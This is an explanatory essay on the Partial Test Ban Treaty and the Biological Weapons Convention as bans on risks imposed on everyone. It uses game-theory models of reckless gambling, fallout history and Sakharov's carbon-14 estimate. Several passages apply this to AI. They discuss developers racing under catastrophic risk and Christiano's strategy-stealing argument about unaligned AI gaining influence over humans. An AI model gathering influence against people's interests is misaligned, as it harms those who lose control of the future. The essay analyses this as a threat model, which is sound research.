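# The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as bans on risks imposed on everyone

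## The two treaties and what they have in common

The Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) of 1963 and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 are Cold War arms control agreements that are still in force. States that joined the PTBT gave up nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. States that joined the BWC gave up weapons that infect people, animals or plants, or poison them with toxins from living things. Each agreement ended, at least on paper, an activity that one government could carry out on its own territory and that endangered people far beyond it.

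### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

A nuclear explosion in the open air throws up radioactive material, called fallout, that settles on the ground, some of it on the far side of the world. Public alarm about fallout grew through the 1950s as the bombs got larger. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the PTBT in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The US Senate approved it on 24 September, according to DocsTeach's *Test Ban Treaty*, and it entered into force on 10 October, when all three governments had ratified it.

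The Partial Test Ban Treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (2019), has five articles, and nearly everything of substance is in Article I. Paragraph 1(a) bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, however small the bomb and wherever the debris goes. Paragraph 1(b) covers "any other environment", which in practice means underground, and bans an explosion there only if it spreads radioactive debris outside the borders of the state that set it off. A state may therefore test underground as long as the debris stays within its borders, and all three original parties kept doing so for decades.

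The ban covers every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. That mattered in 1963 because American engineers wanted to dig harbours and canals with nuclear charges. George Ball, the acting Secretary of State, told President Kennedy that the ban included peaceful explosions because, without additional controls, nobody could easily tell them from weapon tests (quoted in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). The parties also agreed not to encourage or take part in anyone else's forbidden explosions.

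The remaining articles are mostly administrative, with two exceptions. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all three original parties, so each of those three holds a veto. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty creates no inspectorate or organisation and sets no penalty for a breach.

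In the preamble, the three governments named general disarmament as their principal aim, followed by an end to all nuclear tests and to "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". The treaty made real progress only on contamination. Ending all tests was left to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which would also ban underground explosions. The CTBT has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026). It is still not in force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, as the European Union complained in a statement covered by The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*.

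The PTBT has 126 parties, including Taiwan. The most recent to join was Montenegro, in 2006. Ten more states signed the treaty but never ratified it. China, France and North Korea never signed, and neither did the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested hydrogen bombs.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC had a predecessor in the Geneva Protocol, a one-page agreement that banned the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". A conference in Geneva on the arms trade produced it on 17 June 1925, and it has been in force since February 1928. The Trench, a research site on chemical and biological disarmament, counted 147 parties in June 2025.

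The Geneva Protocol banned using germ weapons but not developing, producing or stockpiling them. Even the ban on use was limited, as Jean Pascal Zanders, the founder of The Trench, explains in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, edited by Lele (2025). The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", which makes the Protocol a contract. If one side in a war broke it, the other could respond in kind. It did not protect colonies, insurgent groups or states that had not joined. Many governments made these limits explicit in formal reservations when they ratified it, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Geneva Protocol*, concludes that the result was a no-first-use agreement.

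A promise not to strike first gives an enemy at war some protection. It protects a bystander in a third country much less if the weapon is a contagious disease, since an epidemic that began as lawful retaliation or escaped from a lawful stockpile would reach him just the same. Several European countries built biological weapons in the 1930s and 1940s, after the Protocol, and Japan used them against China.

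The BWC bans the weapons themselves. A disarmament committee in Geneva negotiated it. Governments began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page, sets out its fifteen articles. Each party agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons (Article I), to destroy any it has or convert them to peaceful purposes (Article II), and not to transfer them or help anyone else acquire them (Article III). It must also prohibit the same activities by anyone under its jurisdiction (Article IV).

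In Article I, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to commit the acts it lists, and Zanders stresses how far this is from the wording of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Each party commits itself separately, so a violation by one does not release the others. Most governments have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol. Article I does not list use among the forbidden acts, but the parties declared at a later review conference that hostile use is effectively a violation of it. The US Senate approved the Convention and the Protocol on the same day in December 1974, almost half a century after the Protocol was signed.

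What counts as a biological weapon depends on purpose. The ban covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful ends. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, therefore says the prohibition "is not absolute". A laboratory may keep a flask of live anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government would struggle to justify producing anthrax by the tonne for that purpose. For a wide range of quantities in between, the same organism in the same fermenter is legal or illegal depending on what its owner means to do with it.

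The Biological Weapons Convention also bans equipment and means of delivery, and it is no easier to tell which of these are covered. When one government reserved the right to decide such questions for itself, the United States objected that the ban covers only items whose design shows they could have no other use, or items that someone intended for the banned use. The ICRC remarks that few items would meet such a test. The PTBT has no comparable difficulty, since a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere violates it regardless of intent.

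The BWC has 189 parties, far more than the PTBT. The latest to join were Comoros in February 2025 and Kiribati in May. CBW Events (2025), a reporting service that follows the Geneva meetings, counted eight states that had not become parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified the treaty, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

Like the PTBT, the BWC came without inspectors. A BWC party that suspects another of a violation may consult it or take the matter to the UN Security Council. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) acknowledges that many people call the convention weak because it lacks an institution and formal verification, but says it played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as commentators had feared. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the convention, since many armed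 forces doubted that the weapons were of much use.

Negotiations on a binding addition to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. A new working group has until December 2026 to agree on a package of smaller measures, and its members have now agreed, at least informally, on most of the draft. Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

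### Globally imposed risk

Both treaties deal, at least in part, with a globally imposed risk, which is a danger that one actor's activity creates for people everywhere, most of whom neither chose it nor gain from it. Three other kinds of danger look similar, but states handle them by different means.

One kind of harm is aimed at an enemy. In 1915 German agents infected livestock with anthrax in neutral countries, including Norway and Argentina, before the animals went to the Allies. Lele judges that the loss of a few thousand animals had little effect on the war. The intended victims were the Allies, who had armies and could retaliate. Threats of retaliation and the laws of war, including the Geneva Protocol, exist for dealings between such enemies.

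Harm to a single neighbouring country is a different case. If a smelter poisons a river that flows across a border, the two governments can bargain, sue or quarrel until they settle. When the damage falls on a hundred countries at once, each bears a small share and has little reason to take on the whole burden of stopping it. The PTBT covers both situations. An underground test breaks paragraph 1(b) whether its debris leaks into one neighbouring state or circles the globe.

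Sometimes everyone who bears a risk has accepted it, as mountaineers and volunteers in vaccine trials have. Hardly any global risks are like this, because nobody asks everyone in the world for consent. Americans who disliked atmospheric testing in the 1950s could at least vote against the politicians who ordered it, but Pacific fishermen could not. The definition still needs the word "most", because American tests arguably made America's allies safer. Some people abroad therefore got something in return for the fallout, though they had not agreed to the exchange.

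### A thin, certain harm and an unlikely, enormous one

Fallout and contagious weapons both fit the definition, but they are dangerous in nearly opposite ways. The harm from fallout was close to certain and thinly spread. Every large atmospheric test added some radioactivity to the air, soil and food of people all over the world. Scientists agreed that the material came down, but they disagreed about how much damage a small dose does.

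A contagious weapon may never do any harm, but if somebody uses it or it escapes, it could start an epidemic that nobody can stop at a border. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a testing programme causes 10,000 deaths a year around the world, and that a weapons programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 100 million people. Both cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year. But after twenty years, the tests will have killed 200,000 people, while the weapons programme will have started no pandemic in about 998 cases out of 1,000. Its managers could then sincerely believe that it was safe, although they would have learned almost nothing from those twenty years about whether the yearly chance was 1 in 10,000 or zero.

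A contagious weapon may also infect the side that uses it. The Tartar army besieging Caffa, in Crimea, in 1346 was itself dying of plague when it catapulted its dead over the walls. One tradition holds that people fleeing the town then carried the disease to Italy and so helped to start the Black Death, which killed nearly a third of Western Europe. Lele repeats the story but also describes rats and infected fleas aboard the ships, which would have brought the plague with or without the corpses. The siege is therefore poor evidence about the effects of a weapon, but it does show how easily a contagious disease spreads between besieger and besieged, and from them to a port a thousand miles away. This gives a state a selfish reason to give up contagious weapons. It has no such reason to give up nuclear tests, because the fallout exposes its own people to only a small dose and the tests give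 its armed forces a better bomb.

Many of the agents that the BWC bans do not behave like this. Anthrax, the standard example of a biological weapon, almost never passes from one person to another. German saboteurs in 1915 had to infect animals by injection or with laced sugar. Toxins such as botulinum are not alive and cannot spread from person to person. An anthrax attack on a city might kill an enormous number of people, but it would stay more or less where the attacker put it, so it is a harm aimed at an enemy rather than a risk imposed on everyone. States that joined the BWC gave up a mixture of ordinary weapons and globally imposed risks, so their willingness to join is weaker evidence about how states treat global risks than it first appears.

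Neither treaty fully stopped what it banned. China and France kept testing in the atmosphere for years after 1963, and the Soviet Union helped found both treaties, then secretly violated the BWC for about two decades. An actor that ignores a danger to everyone can gain on more cautious rivals as long as the disaster does not happen. If those who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI are right, some of its developers may now be gaining in this way. When will actors give up an activity that endangers everyone, and what happens if one of them does not?

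## Why an actor who accepts risks to everyone gains an advantage

A state that explodes a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere gets all of the military benefit but shares the fallout with the rest of the world. This alone can make testing attractive, even to a government that would prefer that no state tested. Two small models with invented numbers show how this advantage arises and why it is hard to remove. One covers a harm that is certain, such as fallout, and the other covers an unlikely disaster, such as an epidemic caused by an escaped pathogen.

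### Ten states that may each test

Suppose ten identical states can each test or abstain. A test benefits the state that carries it out by 3 and harms every state, including the tester, by 1. Testing therefore leaves a state 2 better off than abstaining, whatever the other nine do, so all ten test. Each gains 3 and loses 10, ending at minus 7 instead of the zero it would have had if nobody had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

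If some of the states agree to abstain while the others go on testing, each member of the group loses 1 for every outsider. A group of three faces seven outsiders, so each member loses 7, the same as before the agreement. In a group of four, each member loses 6, so four is the smallest group that gains by abstaining together.

| States that abstain | Each abstaining state | Each testing state | All ten together |
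|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −7 | −70 |
| 3 | −7 | −4 | −49 |
| 4 | −6 | −3 | −42 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | −35 |
| 9 | −1 | 2 | −7 |
| 10 | 0 | none | 0 |

States that test do better than states that abstain, however many abstain, because they get the same cleaner air and keep their tests. When four states abstain, a fifth that joined them would lower its payoff from minus 3 to minus 5, so it keeps testing. An abstainer that began testing would fall from minus 6 to minus 7, provided the other three then tested too. The stable outcome is therefore four abstainers and six testers, although each further abstainer would make the ten states 7 better off in total.

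The economist Scott Barrett worked out the general rule in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). Suppose each cooperating state gives up c and brings a benefit of d to every other cooperating state. If the states that sign a treaty decide together what to do, and the rest decide for themselves, the number that sign is the smallest whole number greater than c/d. In the testing game c is 3 and d is 1, so four states sign. This number does not depend on the total number of states, so a world of two hundred identical states would also end up with four abstainers. In laboratory experiments designed to reproduce Barrett's assumptions, researchers found very limited support for this last prediction, so the exact number should not carry much weight.

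Barrett also found that universal agreement is easiest to reach when it achieves the least. Suppose a test is worth 9 instead of 3. If all ten states test, each ends at minus 1, and no group smaller than ten gains by abstaining. If one state left, the agreement would collapse, and because every state knows this, all ten sign. But the treaty makes each state only 1 better off, or 10 in total, while a complete ban in the original game would have been worth 70. Barrett's examples range from a problem where even three countries are too many to cooperate fully to one where 150 can.

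Even states that deal with each other year after year may be unable to deter cheating by threatening to punish it. Suppose all ten have agreed to abstain and one tests anyway. The other nine could respond by testing for a round while the cheat abstains to make amends. Each of the nine would gain 3 and lose 9, ending at minus 6. If they forgave the cheat at once, they would all be at zero. They would rather forgive, and the cheat knows it, so the threat is not credible. In a world of only four states, the three punishers would be at zero whether they punished or forgave, so they could carry out the threat without loss. Barrett therefore insists that a punishment must suit the punishers as a group, since governments can always meet and renegotiate.

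### How well the testing game fits the real treaties

Barrett's later book, *Why cooperate?* (2007), has a chapter on "mutual restraint", or "agreeing what states ought not to do". A table published by AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, lists bans on nuclear testing and the non-use of nuclear weapons in this category. Unlike most international projects, restraint doesn't require anyone to build or pay for anything. Each state gives up the advantage it would have had, and the size of that advantage depends heavily on what its rivals do.

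Barrett admits that real states are not alike. Only four had exploded a nuclear weapon when the PTBT opened for signature, so only a few states' restraint mattered, and most of the others had no tests to give up. France and China, which never signed, were much like the outsiders in the game. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, still counts the treaty as a public health success because the superpowers stopped their atmospheric tests. A partial ban also succeeds in the game, where four abstainers out of ten leave everybody better off than before, including the six that go on testing.

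The dilemma also disappears if a test is worth less than 1 to the tester, because each state then does better to abstain even if no other state does. Barrett thinks something similar happened with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The benefit of banning them was so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. The harder part of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases them out, was attracting poorer countries and stopping production from moving to states outside the treaty.

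Barrett's theory is less useful for the BWC. He argues that a treaty strong enough to deter states from staying out can also deter its members from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had never joined. But his model assumes that every state can see what the others do. The Soviet Union could benefit from other states' restraint while continuing its own weapons programme because they could not see what it was doing.

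### A gamble with everyone's losses

The second model applies to contagious weapons. Suppose two actors can each take up to ten gambles. Each gamble is worth 3 to whoever takes it and carries a 5% chance of a disaster in which everyone loses 100. The disaster can happen only once. A cautious actor compares the gain of 3 with an expected loss of 5 (5% of 100) and refuses. The other actor makes the same calculation but thinks it would lose only 40 in the disaster, so it compares 3 with 2 and accepts.

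After ten gambles the reckless actor is 30 ahead, and there is a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that nothing has gone wrong. In that case it has the recklessness advantage, with more to spend on whatever comes next and a clean record to show its critics. The cautious actor was right about the danger but has fallen behind and looks timid.

In many contests, an actor can keep up with a rival by copying its strategy. Game theorists have proved that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If one existed, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), applies a similar idea to a contest between people and unaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals people do not share. He assumes that for any strategy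 such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Under this assumption, if people began with 99% of the world's resources, they could expect to finish with about 99% of the influence.

Christiano explained in the comments on his post that he meant this as a premise for other arguments, such as an argument that some AI design would turn out acceptably. He does not think it always holds. For instance, he worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time. He also says that unaligned systems might get a one-time advantage by caring more than people do about the distant future. In the gambling game, the reckless actor instead gains an advantage by caring less than others about a disaster.

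Wei Dai, who raised several objections to the post, pointed out that people were using the same phrase for two claims. The narrow one is that humans can match the other side's influence. The stronger one adds that matching it would lead to a good enough outcome. In the gambling game, the narrow claim can hold without the stronger one. If the cautious actor copies its rival, it also gains 30 and keeps its share of the influence. But this brings the total to twenty gambles, and the chance that nothing has gone wrong falls from 60% to 36%. Copying is harmless in noughts and crosses because one side's loss is the other's gain, but in the gambling game both sides can lose, and copying makes that more likely.

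The next table shows how each actor fares on average, counting the disaster as a loss of 100 for the cautious actor and 40 for the reckless one.

| Who takes ten gambles | Chance of no disaster | Cautious actor | Reckless actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the reckless actor | 60% | −40 | 14 |
| Both | 36% | −34 | 4 |

In the table, a cautious actor that is sure its rival will take all ten gambles does slightly better by taking ten too, at minus 34 instead of minus 40. The rival's gambles may already lead to disaster, so each extra gamble adds less than five percentage points to the danger. The cautious actor's ten gambles add 24 points in total, an expected loss of 24, and bring in 30. This assumes that the disaster can happen only once. If it could happen repeatedly, the cautious actor would lose 5 for every 3 it gained by copying its rival.

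### Other ways to answer a reckless rival

The cautious actor could try to deter its rival by threatening to gamble if the rival does. That threat reduces the reckless actor's expected gain from 14 to 4, which is not enough to stop it. It would stop an actor that valued the disaster at 50, since that actor expects to gain about 10 by gambling alone but lose about 2 if its rival joins in. The threat is believable because the cautious actor prefers to gamble once its rival does. But if deterrence fails, the world faces twenty gambles instead of ten.

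Threats that do not add to the danger are better, if they can be made to work. The Montreal Protocol threatens non-members with trade restrictions, and Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, credits this threat with deterring countries from staying out. When Russia threatened not to comply, an implicit threat to its trade was enough. Members had their own reason to carry out such threats, because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. Barrett doubts that trade sanctions would work as well for every problem, because they usually hurt the countries that impose them.

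A cautious actor could pay its rival to stop gambling. In the gambling game, the cautious actor expects to lose 40 from its rival's gambles and the rival expects to gain 14, so a payment of 20 would leave both better off. One objection is that paying rewards recklessness and gives other actors a reason to seem more reckless than they are.

Barrett raises a more technical difficulty. He finds that payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation a self-enforcing treaty can sustain. The testing game shows how this can happen. Suppose the four abstainers pay a fifth state 2 to stop testing. Its restraint saves each of them 1 and the payment costs each of them 0.5, so they go from minus 6 to minus 5.5. But now any one of the original four can leave without ending the cooperation, because the remaining four still gain by abstaining together. The state that leaves resumes testing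 and ends at minus 3, so each of the original four has a reason to go.

Besides payment, rivals could exchange one kind of restraint for another, or agree in advance how to divide the influence at stake. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient bargain whoever holds the rights to begin with. Barrett replies that somebody must also enforce the bargain, and sovereign states have no authority above them to do so. He thinks finding terms that leave every country better off is easier than enforcing them, and he criticises the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change for focusing on emission targets and neglecting enforcement.

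Bargaining also tends to reward the reckless actor. If the talks fail, its expected payoff is 14 and the cautious actor's is minus 40, so the cautious actor, which cares more about the disaster, is the one that needs a deal. Even if they agree that nobody will gamble, the reckless actor can end up richer than if everyone had been cautious.

A cautious actor that is far enough ahead feels no pressure to copy its rival. If it starts with a lead of 50 and the rival gains 30, it is still in front. But the lead doesn't reduce the 40% chance of disaster unless the leader uses it to stop the gambling. Wei Dai seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that, if copying were not going to work, it would make more sense to seek an advantage big enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising at all, or to try to get the world's governments to coordinate on preventing it. However, an actor might take many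 gambles of its own to get such an advantage.

### What a ban changes

If everyone obeyed a ban, every state in the testing game and both actors in the gambling game would have a payoff of zero. The hard part is getting the signatories to obey. Signing doesn't make a test or a gamble less attractive, so a ban has to penalize those who go ahead or convince each party that the others will hold back.

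A ban that binds only the cautious has different effects in the two games. In the testing game it helps, because each state that stops removes one test's worth of harm. In the gambling game it may do no good, because the cautious actor was going to refuse anyway, and it can do harm by removing that actor's threat to copy a rival's gambles. For example, without a ban, the actor that values the disaster at 50 holds back for fear that its rival will follow. If a treaty forbids the rival to gamble, and the rival keeps its promises, this actor can take its ten gambles and expect to come out about 10 ahead, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 40%.

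A ban can also shift the activity to less careful actors. Suppose customers want ten gambles. A careful firm takes five, each with a 2% chance of disaster, and a careless firm takes the other five, each with a 5% chance. The chance that nothing goes wrong is then 70%. If a ban closes the careful firm and the careless one takes all ten, that chance falls to 60%. The members of the Montreal Protocol feared the same kind of shift when they restricted trade with non-members. Where members cannot threaten outsiders with such restrictions, the case for a partial ban on gambles of this kind rests on the hope that more actors will join, or that without the ban cautious actors would have started copying the reckless ones.

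### Three sources of recklessness

An actor may go ahead with a dangerous activity because it cares too little about the loss, thinks the loss unlikely, or expects somebody else to go ahead anyway. The danger to everyone else is the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

Suppose two cautious actors each count the disaster as a loss of 100. If each expects the other to abstain, both abstain, since taking ten gambles alone would leave either of them about 10 worse off on average. If each expects the other to go ahead, both go ahead and end at minus 34, even though neither is indifferent or misinformed. Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, identifies circumstances in which rational players are certain to cause a catastrophe even though avoiding it is in their collective interest.

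These actors need assurance that others will stop too. A treaty can provide some by taking effect only once enough of the important states have joined. The PTBT, for example, took effect only after all three original parties had ratified it. Barrett suspects that in most treaties such clauses serve mainly to coordinate states that are willing to join if others do. A way to check compliance would provide more assurance. An AI developer that would stop if it believed its competitors would stop needs the same assurance.

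Such coordination is easier when everyone knows where the danger begins. If a country is confident enough that others will hold back, and its own restraint will then keep the world on the safe side of a known limit, it has every reason to hold back too. But when nobody knows where the limit is, one more step will probably do no harm, so each country is tempted to take it. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports that Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed that uncertainty about the limit turns the problem back into a prisoners' dilemma. In their experiments, people were then unlikely to cooperate. The gambling game is closer to the case of an unknown limit, since no one can tell in advance which gamble will be fatal.

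Assurance that rivals will stop does not persuade an actor that cares little about the loss to stop too. The actor that counts the disaster as a loss of 40 expects to gain 4 if both sides gamble and nothing if both stop, so it would reject a mutual halt, even a fully verifiable one. Governments or companies that say they are only keeping up with their rivals should welcome a halt that everyone can check, so their response to such a proposal is a rough test of whether they mean it.

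An indifferent actor will respond to a change in what it stands to gain. By its own reckoning, it gains only 1 from each gamble, so a penalty of slightly more than 1 would stop it if the penalty were certain. If inspectors catch only one gamble in four, the penalty has to be more than 4. An actor may be indifferent without malice, as when a government counts deaths at home in full and deaths abroad hardly at all. Anything that makes such a government bear a loss for deaths abroad, such as liability or the loss of an ally, works like a penalty.

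Finally, an actor may care as much as anyone but think the risk is lower. If it puts the chance of losing 100 at 1%, a gain of 3 justifies the gamble. When many actors estimate the risk independently, at least one is likely to reach a figure like this by mistake. If each of ten states has a one in ten chance of badly underestimating the danger, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, and a single state is enough to impose the risk on everyone. Penalties would deter such a state too, but it would regard them as unjust. Evidence of the true risk would be a better remedy, if any existed.

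The evidence that gambling produces tends to mislead. Suppose a third actor thinks there is a 70% chance that the risk is 5% per gamble and a 30% chance that there is no risk. On average it puts the risk at 3.5% and refuses to gamble. It then watches a reckless rival take ten gambles without an accident. If it updates correctly, it now gives the 5% figure a 58% chance, which lowers the average risk to 2.9%, and it starts gambling too. Evidence that might hold it back has to come from elsewhere, such as near misses, laboratory studies or harm that shows up in small amounts before large ones.

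## Fallout as a harm that could be measured and blamed on someone

Scientists could measure the radioactivity of fallout in rain, soil and milk long before anyone could count the people it made ill. Fallout was also easy to trace to the governments responsible, because some of its main ingredients hardly occur in nature and only three governments had exploded nuclear bombs before 1960.

### How fallout travels and reaches the body

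A bomb that splits uranium or plutonium atoms produces about 150 radioactive substances that last long enough to come down as fallout. If it explodes near the ground, the fireball also sucks up soil, and the heaviest particles land near the test site within hours. Lighter particles drift in the lower atmosphere for days and settle in a band around the globe at roughly the latitude of the test. The cloud from a very large bomb rises into the stratosphere, and its debris sinks back over many months and reaches the ground mostly in rain. Black, Bütikofer and colleagues (2013), in *This Is Only a Test?*, cite UN figures that put 12% of all test fallout near the sites, 10% in the latitude bands and 78% in the slow worldwide fallout, most of which landed in the hemisphere where the bomb exploded.

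Iodine-131, one of the three substances in fallout that matter most here, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it is mainly a danger to people downwind in the first weeks. Debris from the Soviet test site in the Arctic was on average three to five months old when it came down in Norway, and less than a two-thousandth of the iodine is left after three months. Iodine lands on grass, cows eat the grass and children drink the milk. The iodine then collects in the thyroid, a gland in the neck, where it can cause cancer. The US government did not publish a full study of the iodine its Nevada tests had spread over the country until 1997. That study left out the other substances in the fallout and all the tests carried out elsewhere, as a National Academies report pointed out.

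Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 28 years, so little of it decays while it is in the stratosphere. It is chemically similar to calcium, so it follows calcium from soil to grass to milk, and then into bones and teeth, where it irradiates the bone and marrow for years.

Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which has a half-life of about 5,700 years. It forms carbon dioxide, plants take it up, and it reaches every living thing. Cosmic rays make carbon-14 in the same way, and all the tests together added only about 2% to the natural stock, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022). He notes that fission fragments such as strontium-90 got much more attention in the 1950s because they had no natural background and were easy to detect. Yet carbon-14 will deliver most of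 the total dose, nearly all of it to people who are not yet born.

### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT), about two and a half times what the designers had predicted. The bomb stood on a reef, and the fireball turned coral into fine white ash.

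According to *US tests in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2022), the forecast a few hours before the test already put three atolls, including inhabited Rongelap, directly in the path of the fallout, although American officials blamed a shift in the wind. The military had warned or moved islanders before earlier tests, but before this one it did neither. It evacuated Rongelap later, but never evacuated some more distant atolls that also received serious fallout, such as Ailuk.

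In *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (2025), Makhijani reports that thyroid doses on the "low exposure atolls" were on average 60% higher than those of the people Soviet authorities evacuated from Pripyat after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. At various times, US government scientists have estimated that the tests would cause between 170 and 500 extra cancers among the Marshallese. In the United States of the 1950s, the same rate would have meant 2 to 6 million extra cancers.

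The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard, which was fishing outside the area that the Americans had closed. By the time they reached port two weeks later, the crew had burns and were losing their hair. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that the boat must have been inside the closed area. Japanese chemists found a form of uranium in the ash which showed that much of the bomb's energy had come from splitting a casing of ordinary uranium, a process that produced a lot of fallout. Inspectors with Geiger counters found radioactive tuna at the fish markets, and more than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

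After this, fallout had an identifiable victim, a date and a responsible government. In 1955 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee on the effects of radiation (UNSCEAR), with members from both Cold War blocs, to collect measurements from around the world. The committee concluded in its first report, in 1958, that even the smallest doses probably cause genetic damage. The Soviet member wanted the committee to call for an end to testing, but the majority refused. Governments could therefore disagree about testing while using the same dose figures. A scientific panel on AI would find it hard to supply shared figures of this kind.

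### Teeth, signatures and opinion polls

The Atomic Energy Commission already knew how strontium-90 got into people. In a secret project called SUNSHINE, its scientists tried to work out how many megatons of nuclear explosions it would take for strontium-90 in human bones to reach a dangerous level. A preface to *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons*, an early report from this work, warned that all the report's figures needed correcting. Some revisions made the hazard look smaller and others larger, and the latest estimate of the limit at the time, by the chemist Willard Libby, was lower than the report's.

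At the end of 1958, a citizens' group in St. Louis, working with local scientists and dentists, began making the same measurement in public through its Baby Tooth Survey. Children's first teeth form before birth and in the first months of life and take up strontium along with calcium, so a tooth that falls out at seven reflects how much strontium the mother and baby took in years earlier. Parents posted the teeth with a card stating when and where the child was born and whether it had been fed breast milk or formula. The laboratory sorted the teeth by year of birth and analysed them in batches, because a single tooth held too little strontium-90 to measure. By 1970 the survey had collected roughly 300,000 teeth.

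The survey's first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels in teeth rose severalfold among children born between 1951 and 1954. Later batches showed that children born in 1963 had about fifty times as much in their teeth as those born in 1950, and that levels fell again once the big tests ended. This was good evidence of exposure, and unlike government tables of fallout readings, it was about particular families' children. But it was not evidence of illness, and it could not show whether any child would get leukaemia as a result.

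In January 1958 Linus Pauling, an American chemist with a Nobel Prize, and his wife, Ava Helen, gave the UN a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Later that year Pauling published an estimate that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would eventually cause 55,000 children to be born with serious defects, 170,000 stillbirths, and 425,000 deaths of embryos and newborns.

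American opinion had moved by then. In 1954 about a fifth of the people Gallup interviewed wanted the United States to stop testing hydrogen bombs. In 1957, 63% wanted it to stop if every other country, including Russia, did the same. Part of the difference must come from the wording, since the later question offered a mutual halt. After the Soviet Union announced its own halt in 1958, most Americans still opposed stopping alone and wanted to be sure that the other side would stop as well.

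The measurements did not quickly stop the testing. The testing powers paused from late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. According to von Hippel, the two countries exploded 264 megatons in 1961 and 1962, 60% of all the megatons ever exploded in the atmosphere. By then UNSCEAR had reported and Pauling had delivered his petition. Whether public alarm or strategy led the leaders to agree to a ban in 1963 is a separate question.

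### Sakharov's estimate

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist in the Soviet bomb programme, calculated in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (1958) that the carbon-14 from one megaton would harm 6,600 people. Writers often report this figure as deaths, but it also includes people with hereditary diseases.

Andrei Sakharov found a way to calculate how much radiation a new atom of carbon-14 would eventually deliver to human tissue without following it through the air, the sea and the food chain for thousands of years. Cosmic rays have made carbon-14 at a steady rate for a very long time, and scientists had measured how radioactive ordinary living carbon is as a result. Dividing that radioactivity by the production rate gives the radiation that each new atom will cause, as long as the environment does not change much. He multiplied this by the number of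 neutrons from a one-megaton bomb and got a dose of 0.00075 roentgens per person, spread over about 8,000 years. A roentgen is roughly 10 millisieverts, and natural sources give a person about 2 millisieverts a year, so the whole dose from one megaton equals about a day and a half of natural radiation.

To estimate how much illness the dose would cause, Sakharov began with hereditary disease. About 2% of babies were born with one, he wrote, and natural radiation of about 10 roentgens over a lifetime caused 5% of those cases. That makes one case for every 10,000 people who each receive 1 roentgen. He tripled this rate to allow for cancer, weakened immunity and other harm, and assumed that 30 billion people would be alive at any time over the next few thousand years. Multiplying 30 billion people by the dose of 0.00075 roentgens and the risk of 3 in 10,000 gives 6,750 cases, which Sakharov's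 rounding reduced to 6,600.

Strontium-90 and radioactive caesium added half as much again, bringing Sakharov's total to about 10,000 victims per megaton. He thought the tests so far amounted to 50 megatons and put the toll at 500,000. Von Hippel notes that the true yield by the end of 1957 was about 95 megatons, which by Sakharov's method would have meant nearly a million victims.

The next table changes one part of the carbon-14 estimate at a time. The row for the first 100 years uses Sakharov's assumption that the dose fades slowly and evenly, which understates the early dose. The row with later dose and risk figures uses those von Hippel takes from UNSCEAR and the US National Academies' 2006 review.

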